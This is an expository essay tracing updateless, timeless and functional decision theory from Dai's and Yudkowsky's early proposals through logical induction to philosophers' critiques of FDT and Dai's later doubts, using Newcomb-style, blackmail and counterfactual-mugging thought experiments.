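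Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault, but he did not understand the theory well enough to be sure. The suspicion is reasonable, because Yudkowsky's formula also selects an action after the agent has learned its number. If one node represents the output of both copies, setting that node to A or B gives both copies the same output. If each copy has its own node, someone still has to specify how the two nodes are related.

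UDT1.1 works here because the copies share their code and their preferences. Agents that differ in either may rank the policies differently, and comparing policies does not determine which compromise they should accept. Dai had hoped that logical correlation would lead such agents to a fair outcome. Since logical correlation failed even between an agent and its own copy, he thought this hope might be misplaced and that a theory might have to specify a fair way to merge preferences.

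### Why policies are not enough

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects a policy can always select the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, so it does no worse by considering other policies too. This argument does not account for the computation needed to compare policies, which number more than a million with just two actions and 20 possible observations.

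They illustrate the benefit with a blackmail problem. A researcher who predicts AI agents perfectly can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy agent at least $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that selects policies sees that refusing will keep the virus from being released.

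Adding policy selection to CDT solves this version but fails if the researcher bases the prediction on an old copy of the agent's source code. A causal agent then treats the prediction as independent of the policy it chooses now, so it still pays. To refuse, it must recognize that its present reasoning and the researcher's prediction depend on the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein therefore present UDT as a combination of policy selection and the idea that an agent should consider changes to its algorithm's logical output. Yudkowsky had reached the second idea independently, and TDT includes only that one.

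### Representing the logical link

The theories also differ in how they trace the effects of that output. TDT uses its causal graph, while Dai's theory uses the mathematical intuition subroutine. Dai called his approach "evidential" and Yudkowsky's "causal", and asked what the causal version gained. Yudkowsky thought the difference might disappear if the agent did not update, but he was not sure.

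Drescher objected that TDT might assume what it was supposed to justify. A two-boxer denies that a change in the agent's choice should carry over to the prediction, and TDT builds in that connection by drawing an arrow in its causal graph. The objection matters more when two programs are merely similar, because nobody can tell by inspection how strong the connection should be. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had only attached a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs, and wanted a formal theory of logical uncertainty. Dai did not see how to assign a probability even to a single unproved mathematical statement, let alone calculate the correlation between two different agents.

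Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs no graph and treats the environment as a program, E, that contains the agent's program, A. The algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that "if A selects this policy, E produces this outcome". It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the blackmail problem, it starts with the outcome in which the agent loses nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, but finds a proof that refusing does, so it returns "refuse". The proof accounts for every copy of the agent, however that copy is represented in the environment.

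This version is a definition rather than a practical method, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. It also has a logical flaw. Suppose A is a program that always selects "low". Then we can prove that A does not select "medium". In standard logic a false statement implies everything, so we can also prove "If A selects medium, the best outcome follows", and the algorithm may recommend "medium" for no good reason. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself, because if it could prove that it would not select a policy, it would select that policy, and the proof would be wrong. But the flaw shows that ordinary implication does not capture what would happen if a program did something it does not do.

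### A mugging that depends on pi

Logical uncertainty also raises the question of how far an agent should go in refusing to update. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, where an even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for the $100. Before anyone computes the digit, the bet looks just like the original. Afterwards, an odd digit is a mathematical contradiction, whereas the coin could have landed heads.

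When the digit is odd, it is unclear how Omega should predict what the agent would do if it were even, because an agent that can calculate pi will discover that it is odd. Nesov suggested that Omega edit the agent's program, replacing the step that tests the digit with the answer "even", and run the rest. A commenter asked how Omega would do this if the mugging depended on whether zero is even. So much of arithmetic depends on that fact that any edit would be arbitrary, and the prediction would vary with Omega's design. Nesov thought the cases differed in degree, since a remote digit of pi affects little else that the agent knows.

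Dai offered a less puzzling reason to pay. An agent that calculates that the digit is even may be the real agent or the edited program inside Omega's prediction. If it can't tell which, it doesn't know whether the digit is really even, so it can pay without believing that mathematics could have been different.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a stronger argument for paying. In its example, an AI that cannot calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the original AI will receive the proceeds. For the original AI, writing a successor that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI will accept, so its successor will pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. If agents should act as they would have programmed themselves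 to act, they need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that no later proof can change.

One commenter resisted this conclusion and tentatively answered that the agent should refuse to pay, because a proof and a coin toss convey different kinds of information. An agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of its possible worlds it is in, whereas an agent that proves a theorem learns that some of the worlds on its list were never possible, which changes the value of the whole policy.

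*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes a compromise in which an agent pays in the mugging with a digit of pi, but calculates the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. That seems sensible, since nobody would want an AI to ignore arithmetic in general, but the agent then needs a rule for deciding which calculations to disregard. It also needs a starting state of logical knowledge, and the choice is more arbitrary than it is for a coin. An AI would refuse to pay if its designers had known the digit when they built it, and would otherwise pay.

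### When the better predictor loses

A similar difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem when the agent has more computing power than Omega, a case known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent simulates Omega and learns what is in box B. Since the contents are then settled, taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000. Omega cannot simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty, and the agent misses the $1 million that a less capable agent might have won.

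*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the problem to Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev. It compares two cases using Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) and ZFC (a stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic sound).

- **The agent one-boxes** when it searches ZFC for proofs up to a fixed length and Omega searches Peano arithmetic without a limit. The agent can prove that Omega will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box, so it takes one and gets $1,000,000.
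- **The agent two-boxes** when the systems are swapped. Now the agent can follow Omega's limited search to the end and learn the prediction. Omega proves that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent gets $1,000.

More computing power therefore hurts only sometimes, when the agent uses it to work out the prediction before considering how the prediction depends on its choice.

Soares and Fallenstein give another example, also from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human cannot simulate the agent but knows that it predicts well, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best response. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. If the human had expected the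 agent to insist on 5, the human would have done best to write 5 too.

Dai had noticed this weakness in August 2009, using a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. If the second player can simulate the first, it becomes certain of the first player's move, and the logical correlation between them disappears. The second player then defects, and the first player defects too because it expects this. The second player might do better by not running the simulation, but in Dai's theory the agent optimizes its output and has no control over how its mathematical intuition works. UDT1.1 does not solve this problem, because an agent that simulates its opponent while comparing policies learns the opponent's move before it has chosen a policy. A logical prior might help here, as it might in the mugging with pi, if it made the agent choose its policy before running the simulation.

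### Logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of logical uncertainty might clarify what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI supplied such a theory in *Logical Induction* (September 2016). Yuan introduced the subject in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. A reasoner that cannot practically calculate the digit should still be able to assign a sensible probability to each possible value.

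Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. Their criterion is that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They constructed an algorithm that meets this criterion, and its probabilities become consistent in the limit. The algorithm also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if no efficient method can predict certain digits of pi better than chance, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 percent to each possible value of those digits, well before it could calculate them.

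This is progress towards replacing Dai's unspecified subroutine, since it shows that a program can form reasonable beliefs about mathematics it has not worked out. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its main guarantees concern the long run, so it may be badly wrong about any particular statement at any particular time. It also revises its probabilities as proofs arrive, so an agent that simply used the latest probabilities would refuse to pay in the mugging with pi once it had calculated the digit.

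Logical induction also doesn't specify what would happen if an agent chose differently. An agent can estimate the probability of an outcome given that its algorithm returns a certain action, but if it is nearly certain that it won't take that action, the estimate may reflect only the strange circumstances in which it would. It might expect disaster from a harmless action because it would take that action only if something had gone badly wrong. TDT and UDT both need an account of logical counterfactuals that avoids such mistakes, and neither had one in 2016.

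## Functional decision theory and its reception, 2017 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2017 paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for academic philosophers. FDT performs surgery on the output of the agent's decision computation, as TDT does, and keeps counting possibilities that the agent's observations have excluded, as UDT does. Most later criticism concerns one of these two inherited features.

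### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with this formula:

**FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))**

- **P** is the agent's probability distribution, which covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical facts.
- **G** is a graph of what depends on what, with arrows for logical as well as causal dependence.
- **x** is what the agent has observed.
- **do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)** is Pearl's surgery. It sets the node for the output of this same rule, run on these same inputs, to the action a.
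- **E(V | …)** is the expected value of the outcome after surgery.

The matching formula for CDT is argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). FDT intervenes on the output of the computation instead of the physical act, and it drops the condition OBS = x. An FDT agent still responds to evidence, because its observation determines which node it intervenes on, but it does not use the evidence to rule out worlds.

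Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows the effect. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor expects this, so these agents nearly always find box B empty.

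An FDT agent that sees a full box chooses the value of the node for "my output on seeing a full box". If it sets the node to one-boxing, there is a 99 percent chance that the box is full, and otherwise the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000, so the expected payoff is $990,010. If it sets the node to two-boxing, the box is probably empty, and the expected payoff is only $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, although it can see the million. By the same reasoning, it pays Parfit's driver, which did not clearly follow from TDT's formula.

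### What came from TDT and UDT

The paper gives little space to how FDT draws on the two earlier theories. Yudkowsky and Soares list Yudkowsky and Dai among six writers with "reminiscent" ideas, and describe their own contribution as a single rule that needs no special adjustments. A working version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, is more explicit, calling FDT a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT.

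In the forum thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave several reasons for the new name, including that "UDT" had come to refer to many different proposals and that some people took it to include a view about anthropic reasoning that FDT does not require. Soares added that Dai did not endorse the paper's use of causal-style graphs for logical facts. Dai wanted the agent to condition on its own output, as EDT conditions on an act, using probabilities that allow for logical uncertainty. As Soares remembered it, this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. The paper leaves room for Dai's approach in a footnote, but says that nobody yet had a definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical statements.

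One of the paper's main arguments against EDT might seem to count against Dai's approach too. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

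The mistake here comes from updating on the letter before conditioning on the choice. If the chance of termites is t, a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 × t on average. A policy of paying loses $1,000 × (1 − t) more, because the letter then arrives whenever there are no termites. An agent that conditions on its policy without updating on the letter therefore also refuses, so the case does not favour surgery over Dai's method.

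### Actions or policies

Like UDT1, FDT's published formula selects an action for the observation the agent has made. UDT1.1 had already changed this to selecting a complete policy. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they prefer a version that selects policies. They left it out to keep the exposition simple, because as far as they could tell, the difference mattered only in dilemmas with several agents.

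A contributor to *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* called this a "downgrade" from UDT1.1 and said the footnote was wrong. Soares replied, in an email that Bensinger posted, that he knew of no case without some coordination between agents. He thought people often attributed to policy selection results that come from not updating. For example, an FDT agent refuses blackmail because of what refusing achieves in the world where no blackmail arrives.

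The thread contains two counterexamples with only one agent. In one, the agent wakes up in a room that is either red or blue and presses button A or button B. A predictor works out which button it would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and pays $100 if the buttons differ. The policy "A in red, B in blue" wins the money. An agent that considers only its output for the colour it sees may win nothing, like the copies in Dai's game.

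In the other example, which does not involve a tie, the agent learns a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then chooses 0 or 1. A predictor who knows the agent's source code estimates p₀, the probability that it chooses 1 after learning 0, and p₁, the probability that it chooses 1 after learning 1. The agent's payoff is p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)². Always choosing 1 earns 1. But if the agent expects to choose 0 in both cases, changing only its choice after learning 0 would earn 1 − 100 = −99, so it stays with 0 and earns nothing. Soares agreed that the claim about multi-agent dilemmas was incorrect, though he still thought that such problems amount to several instances of one agent coordinating before they observe anything.

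*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, which was online by October 2025, turns the point into an argument that FDT fails its authors' own test of reflective consistency. An agent and its exact copy play a prisoner's dilemma in which one is randomly made the guard and the other the inmate:

| Inmate's move | Guard's move | Inmate gets | Guard gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
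| Cooperate | Defect | −5 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | 0 |

Each player knows its role, so the published formula gives them separate nodes, "my output as guard" and "my output as inmate". Surgery on one leaves the other unchanged. Each player then does better by defecting, so they get 0 and −1. Before learning its role, the agent would rather commit to cooperating in both roles, which is worth 3.5 on average, so it would not choose to follow the published formula. Adding a shared computation upstream of both nodes does not help, because surgery on a node cuts the arrows leading into it.

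After a reader pointed to the paper's footnote, the writer accepted that a version of FDT that selects policies would cooperate. The objection therefore applies to the formula in the paper and not to the theory its authors prefer, but the paper gave philosophers that formula to assess.

### Ignoring what the agent can see

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he argues that the theory is wrong. In his example, someone can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer and will never be in a similar situation again. FDT says not to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

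FDT does not always recommend refusing, however. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. If there is a 0.09 percent chance that the blackmailer will mistake a refuser for a payer, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1 percent, the agent pays. If ruin in Schwarz's example also costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent will refuse to hand over the $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million.

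Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we count the letters they never receive. He thinks an engineer designing an agent should count them, but that this doesn't settle what a person holding a letter should do. An engineer could also get the same benefit by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this situation almost never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to arise more often for computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than people.

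In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. A son who followed CDT could avoid the misery by not having children, and he would still exist because of his father's decision. He would be exploiting an FDT agent, much as the CDT agent did in Dai's three-player game.

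Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They could exclude the case of the father and son because the son's existence depends on someone else's behaviour. But they would need to explain why the father's use of the algorithm should count for less than a predictor's model of it. They have no formal definition of fairness. FDT agents always lose a game that rewards players for acting differently from a copy of an FDT agent, even though the payoff depends only on how players act.

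The philosopher William MacAskill objected to FDT with a case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take Right, and she would have left the box empty if she had predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the person can see the bomb.

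A policy of taking Right always costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. People accept far greater risks whenever they drive a short distance to save money. The difficulty is that the person in front of the bomb knows the unlikely event has happened. Someone who finds that decisive will also refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

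Some defenders reply, as Dai did about the mugging with pi, that the person may be a simulation inside the prediction, in which case taking Left harms nobody and keeps the bomb out of the real box. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objects that a person knows they are conscious and the simulation may not be. This is weak, since a simulation that lacked something relevant to the choice would predict it poorly. His better objection is that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care about the real person, which limits the reply to agents that care about their copies.

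One can also defend the choice by treating FDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that, given the chance, people should commit in advance to refusing blackmail and paying Parfit's driver. They could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Someone who keeps it will act as FDT recommends, and need not believe that they can change the past or that the excluded worlds are real. In the Bomb case, they would take Left out of loyalty to their earlier self. This makes the behaviour easier to understand and explains how two people can agree about the best policy but disagree about the act. Schwarz could accept all of this and still say that breaking the commitment is the rational thing to do once the bomb is visible.

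### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's other main objection is to the surgery. If FDT returns "one-box" for certain inputs, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two-box" for them, yet the agent has to work out what would happen if it did. By standard logic, the agent could conclude both that box B would be empty if it two-boxed and that box B would be full. The proof-based version of UDT had the same flaw. Schwarz adds that probabilities revised on an impossible supposition may no longer obey the rules of probability. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed when it supposes a different output for one problem, such as whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same.

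Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what a conjecture would imply before they know whether it is true, and people can often tell when someone else is predicting them. An FDT agent needs only enough of this ability to judge how a prediction of its action would change. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has a similar problem, since a deterministic agent can perform only one action but must imagine performing others. The comparison is imperfect because a different physical act is at least logically possible.

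Logical induction partly addresses the worry about probabilities but does not supply the missing counterfactuals. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* looks for a way to tell which imagined FDT worlds are "contaminated" by contradiction. The paper is speculative and acknowledges that FDT has no axiomatic system to which such a test could apply.

Schwarz suggests that the agent should instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible. This works well when a predictor has studied the agent, because she would have made a different prediction about a different kind of agent. It works less well for two computers that run the same program far apart, since one could have been a different kind of agent without affecting the other. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent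 would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts the new one, which brings back the original problem.

### What counts as the same computation

MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Whether it performs the same calculation as ours seems to depend on how its users read the symbols. If so, whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm may also depend on interpretation, and FDT's advice would depend on it too.

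The calculator case is manageable because anyone who learns one display can work out the other by changing the sign, so both can depend on a single node. An early reply in *i want to review fdt are my criticisms legitimate* similarly says that a decision theory should recognize two algorithms as equivalent if they compute the same function, even by different methods.

FDT is harder to apply to algorithms that are only roughly alike. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his algorithm's output would also change the output of his brother's, or of a nearly exact copy of himself. He argues that unless a predictor simulates the agent exactly, FDT gives no definite answer even in Newcomb's problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full statement of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity", but does not consider one necessary for the classic problems.

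*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this gap favours Dai's approach. Two real agents will approximate their decision theory in slightly different ways, so each has its own node. If one agent performs surgery on its node, the other's output stays the same, and both defect. If each instead conditions on its own output, it can treat its cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. But conditioning also picks up correlations that FDT was meant to ignore, such as one produced by a gene that makes people likely to two-box.

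Some of these disputes concern the facts of a case rather than the theory. As *the entangled dimensions of decision theory* points out, people can disagree about whether a predictor simulates the agent or relies on a crude statistic, separately from what the agent should suppose when it considers an act. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor only checks whether the agent's professor was a two-boxer. But many methods of prediction fall between that and an exact simulation, and FDT has no rule for when a prediction starts to depend on the agent's decision.

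### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure his theory was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of thought as a source of new puzzles instead of an advance. He soon added that this was probably unfair, since he did not recall objecting when MIRI sent him drafts. Early on, UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long. By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

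One puzzle on Dai's list concerns values that refer to oneself. Suppose someone is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, since they are equally likely to become either copy. Afterwards, the chooser wants the one scoop for itself. UDT avoids the conflict by giving the agent preferences about whole worlds, which rules out this kind of selfishness. Dai thinks humans seem to have such values, and doesn't know what they should do about them.

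He also asks how people could use the theory, since they cannot read their own source code to work out how their choices correlate with another agent's. He lists "commitment races" too, in which each agent tries to commit before thinking about what the others will do, so that they have to adapt to it. An agent that refuses to update on its own calculations may be drawn into such a race. Martín Soto and Abram Demski, who were using logical induction to build agents of this kind, reported in the comments that they had run into the same problem.

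The discussion was liveliest on an old problem, that a few unrecognized CDT agents can do well among followers of TDT or UDT and so have no reason to switch. One commenter found this no more troubling than cheaters benefiting when nobody suspects them. Another, who works on the learning theory infra-Bayesianism, argued that no theory could avoid such results. In a game of chicken, any sensible driver swerves for a rock that always goes straight. Two drivers who follow the same ideal theory must get equal results on average, so the rock does better against either of them than they do against each other.

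Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, whereas a CDT agent can consider changing to UDT and find good reason not to. The commenter then described agents that first demand their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee the payoffs its members demand. In Dai's three-player game, three identical agents of this kind all cooperate. If they lower their demands at different speeds, one may defect while the other two cooperate, or all three may defect. A CDT agent could therefore adopt some version of the method without losing its advantage.

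Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but the result depends on each agent's initial beliefs, and he said that choosing them arbitrarily would be unsatisfying. He remained reluctant to greatly lower his probability that UDT had been "a wrong turn".
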